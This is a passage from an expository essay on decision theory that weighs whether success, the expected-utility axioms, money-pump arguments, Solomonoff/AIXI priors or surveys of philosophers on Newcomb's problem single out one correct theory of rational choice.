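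This makes the measure precise but not neutral, because followers of UDT already use it to choose. Demski has a better argument that the theories aren't on a par. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for their future problems, they would often pick FDT by their own standards, while followers of FDT would keep FDT. Defenders of CDT can reply that a criterion doesn't have to be a good procedure.

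*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. Its author thinks there is a way out that starts from the common observation that the two sides are trying to do different things.

### Decision theory as an experiment

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes a more systematic way to compare how well agents do. He likens decision theorists to scientists testing a drug, who vary the treatment, hold other things fixed and see how many patients recover. Decision theorists can use thought experiments to vary something about an agent, hold other things fixed and work out how much value results.

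On this approach, the support for a theory comes from how well agents do when they follow it, not from the appeal of its axioms. Greene borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer heads to tails, and if they pick at random they will win half the time. Real people do better because most of them say heads. Schelling thought that if a rule for coordinating works best, it is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

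In an ideal test, according to Greene, the agents have accurate beliefs, they can think for as long as they need to, and nobody rewards or punishes them for the theory they follow. He points out that a flu drug isn't ineffective just because someone poisons all the patients who take it.

In Newcomb's problem, the result of comparing how well agents do depends on what we vary. Greene uses a version from James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse. If we vary only whether you accept, your account stays the same and accepting leaves you $1,000 richer. If we vary which theory you follow, starting before Friday, the prediction changes too, and a theory on which you refuse will usually make you a millionaire. These comparisons correspond to two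 of the eight readings of "better" in *Decision Theory Anti-realism*.

The approach does settle some questions. In the smoking case, changing someone's choice or her decision theory won't change her genes, so smoking comes out better in either experiment.

But the approach isn't neutral about Newcomb's problem, because we first have to decide whether to vary acts or theories. Greene prefers to vary theories because he finds it odd to think of rationality as a hindrance. He suggests that once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the most rational agents should tend to do best. Two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to this.

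The result of a comparison can also depend on when the experiment starts. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, nothing she later believes about decision theory can affect it. Greene says that an experiment that started before the forecast would then test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. A follower of FDT would still take one box, because the forecast still depends on her procedure in the sense she cares about. So two people who put success first can still disagree about when to start measuring it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test.

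### Cooperators and defectors

Even if everyone agreed to vary theories instead of acts, they would still have to decide how many agents' theories to vary at once. Wei Dai raises this problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, with a case he calls 2TDT-1CDT. (TDT is timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.) Most agents in a population follow TDT or UDT, and a few follow CDT. No agent can tell which theory another follows. They pair up at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once.

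Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that 90% of the agents choose as if choosing for everyone like them. If they cooperate, each can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. If they defect, everyone defects and each gets 1. So they cooperate. The other 10% follow CDT and defect, and each can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

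| Population | Cooperators' average | CDT followers' average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | 3 | – | 3 |
| 90% cooperators, 10% CDT | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| All CDT | – | 1 | 1 |

Within the mixed population, followers of CDT do much better than cooperators. Nobody is rewarding them for their theory, and everyone draws opponents from the same pool, so Wells can't say that they had better opportunities. The "why aren't you rich?" argument, usually made against CDT, therefore counts against the cooperators here. But a whole population of cooperators averages three times as much as a whole population of CDT followers.

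The result doesn't depend on the 90%. If a share p of the population cooperates, each cooperator averages 3p and each follower of CDT averages 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is always more. If the richer agents had more children, the share of CDT followers would grow and everyone's average would fall. Once the cooperators made up less than a third of the population, they would expect less than 1 from cooperating, so they would defect too. Everyone would then get 1, the lowest average the population can have.

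A defender of FDT could say that the CDT followers do well only because they defect among cooperators, and that someone who defected out of spite would do just as well. This is true, but in Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box on a hunch also does just as well as someone who takes it because of a theory. So if the defender's point shows that the result doesn't support CDT, the same reasoning shows that Newcomb's problem doesn't support FDT.

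The case also weakens Demski's argument that followers of other theories would often want to switch to FDT. A follower of CDT in this population has no reason to switch, because she would get about 2.7 instead of about 4.6. A cooperator wouldn't switch to CDT either, because she would expect the other cooperators to reason as she does, and they would all get 1. Each is right by her own calculation, since the follower of CDT supposes that only she changes, while the cooperator supposes that everyone like her does.

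Success can still rule out a theory whose followers do worse on every reasonable comparison. It can't decide between CDT and FDT here, because comparisons within and between populations favour different theories. Someone who believes in uniqueness could argue that one comparison is the right one, but would need a reason other than the scores.

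## Whether the axioms of rational choice single out one theory

Someone who believes that only one theory of rational choice is correct might also look for support in mathematics. If all rational agents satisfy a few simple conditions, and only one way of choosing satisfies them, then that is the only rational way to choose, regardless of who gets rich. The best-known argument of this kind rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

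### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to each possible outcome with a known probability. A ≻ B means that an agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that she likes A at least as much as B. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms, in which p and q are always strictly between 0 and 1.

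| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B is between A and C, she prefers a high enough chance of A (and otherwise C) to B, and B to a low enough chance | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q, pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C |
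| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p and C |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

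The traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff illustrates how the proof works. Suppose someone offers her a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Given the axioms, we can replace Bangkok with the lottery she likes equally well. She then has a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. So she should prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff to the coin toss, and the coin toss to a 35% chance of Cardiff. We can reduce any lottery over the three cities to some chance of Cardiff in this way, and that chance serves as the lottery's utility.

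According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, theorems like this provide the most compelling arguments for maximizing expected utility. A realist would like them because none of the axioms mentions utility, yet together they imply a quantitative theory. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey also reached expected utility from other starting points, a little like the way different definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent in the 1930s. But the theorem establishes only what follows from the axioms, so a realist also needs a reason to think that rational agents satisfy them.

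### Money pumps

Philosophers often defend the axioms with money pumps, in which someone who violates an axiom pays for something she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

One of his examples is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

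Suppose she has the cup with one lump and will pay $1 to swap any cup for one she prefers. She pays $1 to swap it for the cup with three lumps, $1 to swap that for the cup with two, and $1 to swap that for the cup with one. She now has the cup she started with and $3 less. After 100 rounds she will have lost $300.

If she knew these three offers were coming, she could protect herself by stopping after the first swap. But Gustafsson has a version that works on someone who knows all the offers in advance. She has the cup with one lump, and the trader offers to end the trading if she pays him $1. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps in exchange for her cup. If she refuses that too, he will offer her three.

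She can work backwards. She would accept the last offer because she prefers three lumps to one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. Her choice now is therefore between one lump for $1 and two lumps for free. If she prefers one lump strongly enough, she will pay $1 to keep the cup she already had.

Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that circular preferences are a problem even if there are no such traders around, because being open to exploitation is only a sign of what is wrong with them. Whichever cup the coffee drinker chooses, there is another she would rather have, so her preferences can't settle which one to choose.

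### Options that can't be compared

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) cites his view as a reason to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It isn't obvious that a rational person must prefer one of these outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them.

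The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a more personal example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A woman can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she has no preference between them. If she were indifferent, taking a dollar away from one option would make her prefer the other. But suppose it doesn't. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. She prefers A to A−, but can't rank B against either.

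She seems open to a money pump. She has the egg, and a trader offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg back for the album and $1. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less $1, so she may accept again. She would then have A− when she could have kept A.

Thornley points out that she doesn't have to make both swaps. She can follow a simple rule of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took the album, so she won't take A−.

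He also argues that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming, can work backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down A, and the rule now forbids some option X that she prefers to everything else available. The rule forbids X only if she prefers A to X, so by transitivity she also prefers A to all the other options. But then she would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and she would have kept A.

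Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump, in which he thinks someone with incomplete preferences has to pay. The woman has the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

1. She can keep the egg and pay him $1.
2. She can keep the egg and pay him $2.
3. She can swap the egg for the album.
4. She can swap the egg for the album and pay him $1.

Suppose that even a $2 difference wouldn't make her prefer the egg to the album, or the album to the egg. If she reaches the fourth offer, she might accept it or refuse it. So she should accept the third, because refusing could leave her with the album and $1 less, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second offer, she might therefore pay $2 for the egg or go on to get the album. So she should accept the first offer and pay $1 to keep her own egg, because refusing could cost her $2 instead,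 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg with $1 less.

Thornley's rule protects her here too. If she refuses the third offer, the rule forbids her from accepting the fourth, so she can refuse every offer and keep the egg for free. Gustafsson had already considered a similar approach, on which people stick to their plans unless they prefer not to. He accepts that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it does. When the woman faces the fourth offer, she can no longer get the album for free, and he thinks only the options still open to her should matter.

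Thornley and Gustafsson are partly answering different questions. Thornley was criticizing a claim, popular among AI safety researchers, that theorems show any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited. He wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would have complete preferences, and for that purpose it's enough that an agent without them can easily avoid exploitation. Gustafsson wants to know whether incomplete preferences are irrational.

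Gustafsson's assumption that only the remaining options matter is also controversial within decision theory. In the counterfactual mugging, a follower of UDT hands over $100 because of what would have happened had the coin landed tails, which is no longer possible. She rejects the assumption, so a realist must show that UDT is wrong before using the assumption to defend completeness against her.

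Other philosophers have tried to say how people with incomplete preferences should choose. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only a weaker condition that roughly forbids circular preferences like the coffee drinker's. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a formal rule for choosing among plans and derives conditions under which someone who follows it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

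However, avoiding sure losses doesn't settle every question. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar, so it seems the woman has to take it. But however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the left box's contents to the right's, so it also seems she may take either. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to take the left box. Even if completeness isn't a requirement of rationality, a realist still has to find out which of the principles behind these two conclusions is one.

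Real people's preferences may be further still from the axioms. The choice data in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) violate both completeness and transitivity. Some existing theories give up completeness but keep transitivity, and others do the reverse. A theory that gives up both can be consistent, but nobody has yet worked one out in the form economists normally use for choice under uncertainty.

### The Allais choices

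Independence faces a different problem, which is that many people violate it and don't want to change their minds. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

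Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than take even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

No utilities can make sense of both choices. In each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. Without it, L1 is the same as L3, and L2 is the same as L4. If u($2,400) is the utility of $2,400, and so on, then someone who prefers L2 to L1 must have

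0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500),

and someone who prefers L3 to L4 must have the reverse.

One response is that the table leaves out regret. Getting nothing would be worse after turning down a certain $2,400. If we count getting nothing with regret and getting nothing without it as different outcomes, the two choices no longer conflict with independence. But in the same way we could explain away almost any violation of any axiom, and then the axioms would rule out almost nothing. Gustafsson thinks we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

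In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak lets people give extra weight to the worse possibilities. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p) rather than p. Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. Suppose someone has an even chance of 100 units of utility or none, and r(p) = p². The gamble is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, whereas its expected utility is 50.

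If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, squaring is too cautious to produce both Allais choices, because she would then prefer L4 to L3. She makes both choices if r(p) is p to the power 1.2, since L1 is then worth about 2,398, L2 2,400, L3 661 and L4 658.

Someone with these preferences is vulnerable to Gustafsson's money pump for independence. Suppose she has L2, and a trader will let her swap if one of the first 34 tickets comes up, giving up her $2,400 for a 33/34 chance of $2,500. She will accept the swap if that happens, since she values the gamble at about $2,412. Keeping L2 will therefore give her L1, which she values at $2,398. If the trader offers before the draw to cancel the swap for $1, she will pay and end up with $2,399, when she could have had $2,400 by refusing to swap.

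She could instead plan to refuse the swap and keep to her plan. This is harder to defend than Thornley's rule, because she would prefer to swap when the time came. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against the preference one has when choosing. Someone who sympathizes with UDT may again disagree.

If independence isn't a requirement, several theories could replace expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) defend one on which people's attitude to risk can depend on how much is at stake. On their theory, someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either of them and letting a coin toss decide. Buchak's theory doesn't guarantee this. Other philosophers avoid the question of independence by letting the value of winning nothing depend on what one could otherwise have had. So giving up the axiom would make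 it harder to argue that only one theory is correct.

### Whether it pays to satisfy the axioms

An agent that is open to exploitation could have more important concerns. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, because otherwise people could exploit them, and competent systems don't let that happen.

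Gustafsson starts by pointing out that nobody has a real money pump for continuity. His example is someone who would like a second candy bar but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get it. She would pay a penny to avoid such a risk, however small. That may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because her penny buys a lower risk of death.

Bales also thinks the benefits of being unexploitable are smaller than they look. To money-pump the coffee drinker, a trader would have to know her preferences and have the right cups of coffee. Most swindlers instead lie, make threats, or take advantage of knowing more than their victims, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of that.

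Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Programmers who spend their time making a system's preferences satisfy them could have spent it teaching the system about financial markets. Calculating expected utilities exactly can take an impossible amount of computing power if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world.

Successful organizations don't seem to find it worthwhile to eliminate cyclic preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, and majority voting can produce cycles. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, like the coffee drinker.

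Bales concludes that AI systems may face some pressure to approximate expected utility maximizers, especially where they are likely to meet agents that would exploit them. This weakens the argument that competent agents must satisfy the axioms exactly. Someone can still hold that rationality requires satisfying the axioms whether or not doing so benefits the agent, but she needs a different argument for this.

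### Acting as if

An agent who satisfies all the axioms acts as if she were maximizing expected utility, but she need not calculate anything or have the beliefs and values we use to represent her.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences. For example, if someone would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, we can infer that she thinks heads more likely. If her preferences satisfy his stronger axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with utilities, represents her as maximizing expected utility.

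Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out that we could represent the same person in other ways. Suppose we measure her confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so that a probability of p becomes 9p + 1. Her confidence in heads is 5.5, and so is her confidence in tails, but her confidence that one or the other will happen is 10, although the two numbers add up to 11. This breaks the laws of probability. But if we also say that she subtracts 1 from each number before multiplying it by a utility, she makes the same choices as before.

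Her choices therefore can't show that her real degrees of belief are probabilities. We might prefer the usual representation because it is simpler, but that reason is not part of the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argued that representation theorems consequently can't show that people should have probabilistic beliefs or maximize expected utility. If "her credences" just means whatever numbers the theorem supplies, they obey the laws of probability by definition. If it means a real state of mind, she could satisfy every axiom and still have incoherent credences.

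Jeffrey's version of the theory determines even less, since the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that differ on which of two things is more likely. James Joyce doesn't mind this, because he doesn't think reasonable conditions on preferences should be enough to determine someone's beliefs.

Bales adds that if we can choose both the probabilities and the utilities freely, we can represent any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We could say that she likes bananas best at one o'clock, carrots at two and apples at three. To learn anything from someone's maximizing expected utility, we need to know something about what she could reasonably want.

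The theorem doesn't help with Newcomb's problem either. Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept all four axioms and rank lotteries by expected utility, because they disagree about which lottery each choice amounts to. An evidential decision theorist treats taking one box as a 99% chance of $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist treats the chance as her present credence that the box is full, and treats taking both boxes as the same lottery with $1,000 added to either outcome. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which is a form of evidential decision theory, and Joyce (1999) proved one for causal decision theory.

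### Predicting with the shortest programs

A realist might hope to do better with belief. The laws of probability don't determine our initial probabilities, but in the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to set them for any subject. We treat each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a series of observations. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. As observations come in, we discard the programs whose output doesn't match and use the weights of the rest to make predictions. After seeing 01010101, we would strongly expect a 0 next, because "print 01 forever" is a very short program. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but programmers can approximate it.

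Marcus Hutter later turned this method of prediction into a theoretical agent called AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's weights to programs that describe how the world responds to its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is probably the best candidate for a simple and fully general theory of ideal thought and choice.

However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Each language corresponds to a reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. The choice of machine matters less for prediction as evidence comes in. If a 100-bit program can translate from one machine's language to another's, then switching machines can reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most about 2¹⁰⁰, and enough data will overcome even a factor that large.

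Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection, because what it observes depends on what it does. Suppose that on some machine, a very short program describes a world in which an agent that stops sitting still never gets any reward again. If AIXI uses that machine and gets a modest reward for sitting still, it will keep sitting still and never find out that moving is safe. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy in this way, provided that the policy keeps earning enough reward.

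Researchers had also defended AIXI on the grounds that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that the same is true of every policy, including one that never does anything. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. This is less of a problem for a structural realist, since the theory is still short and general, but someone who believes in uniqueness would have to show that one machine is the right one.

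### Whether evidence fixes one credence

Philosophers have had a similar debate about people. Suppose two jurors hear the same evidence, reason carefully, and end up 60% and 80% confident that the defendant is guilty. According to the uniqueness claim about belief, at most one of them has the rational level of confidence. Permissivists think both could be rational.

Roger White (2005) argued against permissivism by imagining a pill that makes a juror believe, at random, either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. If the evidence allows both beliefs, she could take the pill instead of thinking about the case, which seems absurd. Miriam Schoenfield (2014) replied that people have different standards for weighing evidence, and that each person can reasonably think her own are the most likely to lead her to the truth. The juror shouldn't take the pill, because it might give her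 a belief that her own standards count against. But another juror with different standards could still be rational.

Choosing a reference machine is a bit like choosing such standards. In both cases, people who make different initial choices will often come to agree if they share enough evidence, as long as none of them ruled out the truth at the start. Their initial choices matter more when evidence is scarce.

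A realist could look for a principle that determines the right starting point. One candidate is the principle of indifference, on which we should give equal credence to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. But suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible lengths, there is a 1/2 chance that the next cube's sides are shorter than 1 cm. If we spread it evenly over the possible volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, the chance is 1/8. The principle doesn't determine whether we should use lengths or volumes.

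### Why winning isn't enough

Some people think we can avoid these questions by adopting whatever standards of belief and choice win. In *Winning isn't enough*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue that this gives us very little guidance, whatever we mean by winning.

Rationality might mean avoiding dominated strategies, as in the money pump arguments. But at most, these arguments show that our behaviour should be consistent with some set of probabilities and utilities. Someone who thinks a defendant is almost certainly guilty and someone who thinks he is almost certainly innocent can both avoid sure losses. We don't even need exact credences. A person might say only that her credence that a new policy will help is between 20% and 70%. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that she can still avoid sure losses if she uses Petersen's rule to choose among plans.

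We might instead mean doing well in the long run. Theorems about methods that eventually perform as well as possible assume that we can keep trying and see how things turn out. DiGiovanni and Clifton work on AI safety, where some mistakes may be permanent and nobody can observe most of the effects they care about.

A method's past success is a reason to trust it only if we have reason to expect it to keep working. People who judge their friends well by instinct shouldn't pick stocks the same way, and we know this because we have some idea of why instinct works for friends. If we justify that idea by its own record, we need a reason to trust that record too, and so on. Occam's razor has the same problem. The razor's record fits "the razor works until next Tuesday and then stops" just as well as "the razor always works", and we prefer the second because it's simpler, which is itself an appeal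 to the razor.

Finally, we might say that a standard wins if it recommends what already seems sensible. DiGiovanni and Clifton think this is backwards for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, because they should want to know which actions have good consequences before deciding which are sensible.

DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that we have to rely partly on principles we accept for their own sake, such as Occam's razor. A normative realist might welcome this, since it leaves room for facts about which of these principles are correct, but they don't think we need such facts. They suspect that in some sense anything goes, but that we can still reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as we do in ethics. One principle they find compelling is to suspend judgment when the others don't settle what to believe. Someone who accepts this principle will often have no exact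 credence, so a realist who thinks evidence always fixes one would have to explain what is wrong with the principle.

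## Whether decision theorists are converging

If neither winnings nor axioms settle which decision theory is correct, someone who believes there is a single correct theory could still look for evidence in whether decision theorists are converging. If there is one, their views should have moved closer together since Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969.

### From Nozick to Psycho Button

Richard Jeffrey had set out the evidential theory four years before Nozick's paper. He saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as news, because "you make the news". Many philosophers concluded from Newcomb's problem that there was a difference. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Brian Skyrms developed causal alternatives.

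Gibbard and Harper built their version of causal decision theory on a theory of "if" sentences, while Lewis and Skyrms divided up the possibilities according to what the agent can't influence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, mentions an argument by James Joyce that these theories are effectively equivalent. If so, that is some evidence that they were describing the same thing, although they had all set out to judge acts by what they cause rather than by what they indicate. Dorst's objection to Gibbard and Harper's version also suggests that the theories aren't fully equivalent.

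In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published several counterexamples to CDT. In one, Psycho Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, dying is worth −100, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. He thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a psychopath if he presses and a 5% chance if he doesn't. Since he doesn't expect to press, his present credence is about 5%. Pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, so on the causal calculation it is worth

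0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5,

and he should press. But if he learned that he was going to press, he would value pressing at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. Many people think he would be mad to press, including some who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theorists could have Paul recalculate as he deliberates. As he leans towards pressing the button, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath. Once his credence passes 1/11, pressing looks worse than not pressing, and he starts to lean towards leaving it alone. Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have developed versions of CDT that work roughly this way, in which an agent like Paul can end up indifferent between his options.

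### Gallow's repair

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, proposes a larger change, using a lopsided version of the case in which Death has predicted where the agent will go. If she goes to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there. If she goes to Aleppo, there is only a 60% chance that Death is there. Living is worth 10 and dying 0. The causal value of each trip depends on where she expects to go:

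| | She is sure she will go to Aleppo | She is sure she will go to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going to Aleppo | 4 | 9 |
| Value of going to Damascus | 6 | 1 |

Whichever city the agent settles on, CDT then favours the other. Gallow is bothered less by the change of mind than by how predictable it is. The agent could have known from the start what her decision would reveal about Death, so she should have taken that into account before deciding.

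Gallow distinguishes news about what the world already contains, such as a million dollars in a box, from news about how much the choice itself improves things. Followers of EDT count both kinds, and followers of CDT ignore both. Gallow counts only news about improvement. If the agent goes to Aleppo, she should expect to do 2 worse than she would have done in Damascus. If she goes to Damascus, she should expect to do 8 worse than she would have done in Aleppo. The news is less bad if she goes to Aleppo, so on Gallow's view she should go there.

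In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one, so Gallow's agent takes both. By the same rule, Paul should not press the button. If he presses it, he should expect to have made things worse by 89, whereas if he doesn't, he should expect to have done only 4.5 worse than by pressing.

David Barnett independently defends a theory that gives the same answers as Gallow's when there are two options, and one version of Ralph Wedgwood's theory gives them too. But the agreement doesn't extend to three options. Gallow imagines three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor who is 80% reliable. There is $50 in R if the predictor forecast P, $150 in P if the forecast was Q, and $100 in Q if it was R. The other two boxes are empty in each case. In pairwise comparisons, the improvement news favours P over Q by 115, Q over R by 80, and R over P by 15. Barnett accepts these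 circular preferences. Gallow thinks they are irrational and has the agent ignore the weakest of the three comparisons, which leaves P first, Q second and R last. The method comes from a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman devised for elections with the same kind of circle.

In a few strange cases, Gallow's theory favours a dominated option, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the world is like. Many two-boxers will dislike this, since two-boxers usually argue that nobody should choose such an option. Gallow thinks the theory is right about these cases, because the dominated options in them look rational.

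Other causal decision theorists don't see the need for a repair. Schwarz, in *Posts on: Decision Theory*, thinks two-boxing is clearly right and isn't impressed by any of the supposed counterexamples. He does worry about how to state the theory. An agent who follows CDT needs to know what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and she didn't raise her hand. If she had raised it, either a law would have failed or the universe would have started out differently, and neither seems right. Schwarz also isn't sure what an agent should do when no option looks best once she has chosen it and there is no stable way to remain undecided.

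### What philosophers answer

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed philosophers about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of the 931 philosophers in the 2009 survey (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 198 (21.3%) accepted or leaned towards taking one. The remaining 441 gave another answer, which could mean that they skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.

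Bourget and Chalmers asked a wider range of philosophers in 2020. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one, out of 1,071 people. These percentages look higher partly because they leave out the 714 respondents who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. When Bourget and Chalmers looked at similar departments and counted the answers as they had in 2009, very little had changed:

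| | One box, 2009 | One box, 2020 | Two boxes, 2009 | Two boxes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar departments | 21.3% | 20.1% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| People who answered both surveys | 23.1% | 21.7% | 35.0% | 33.5% |

Among those who took a side, about 60% were two-boxers in both years, whichever row we use. The people who answered twice are more interesting, since they had eleven more years to read each other's arguments. Some of them may have switched sides, but any switches nearly cancelled out.

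Specialists lean more heavily towards two boxes. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 19 of the 31 decision theorists in the 2009 survey favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* found that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Among those who took a side, the two-boxing share rose from 70% to about 78%, but the second group came from a wider range of departments. In departments like those in the first survey, about 16 of the 21 decision theorists who took a side in 2020 favoured two boxes, or 76%. If one of those 16 had chosen one box instead, the share would have been 71%.

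Specialists lean toward two-boxing, while philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey split almost evenly, with 40 for one box and 35 for two. This difference could arise because people who study the problem come to see that two-boxing is right. It could also arise because students who find two-boxing absurd may be less likely to become decision theorists.

Another large group of people who have read a lot about decision theory also mostly favours one box. In a 2012 survey of readers of LessWrong, the website where much of the discussion of UDT took place, 726 chose one box and 78 chose two. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that nearly all the posts on decision theory there had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Commenters added that many readers first met the problem through Yudkowsky, who argued forcefully for taking one box. More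 exposure to decision theory therefore seems to go with two-boxing in one community and one-boxing in the other, as we would expect if people mostly pick up the answer from those around them.

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* considers another explanation, that one-boxers identify with the algorithm they run and two-boxers with their bodies. The survey gives this little support, since two thirds of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity favoured the psychological view, on which people are roughly their minds and not their bodies.

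The survey also can't show how many philosophers support EDT. Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as evidential decision theorists. Many thought that someone committed to one-boxing would probably find a million dollars waiting for her, and agreed that this argument would also support taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case in which followers of EDT take both.

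### How a follower of EDT might take both boxes

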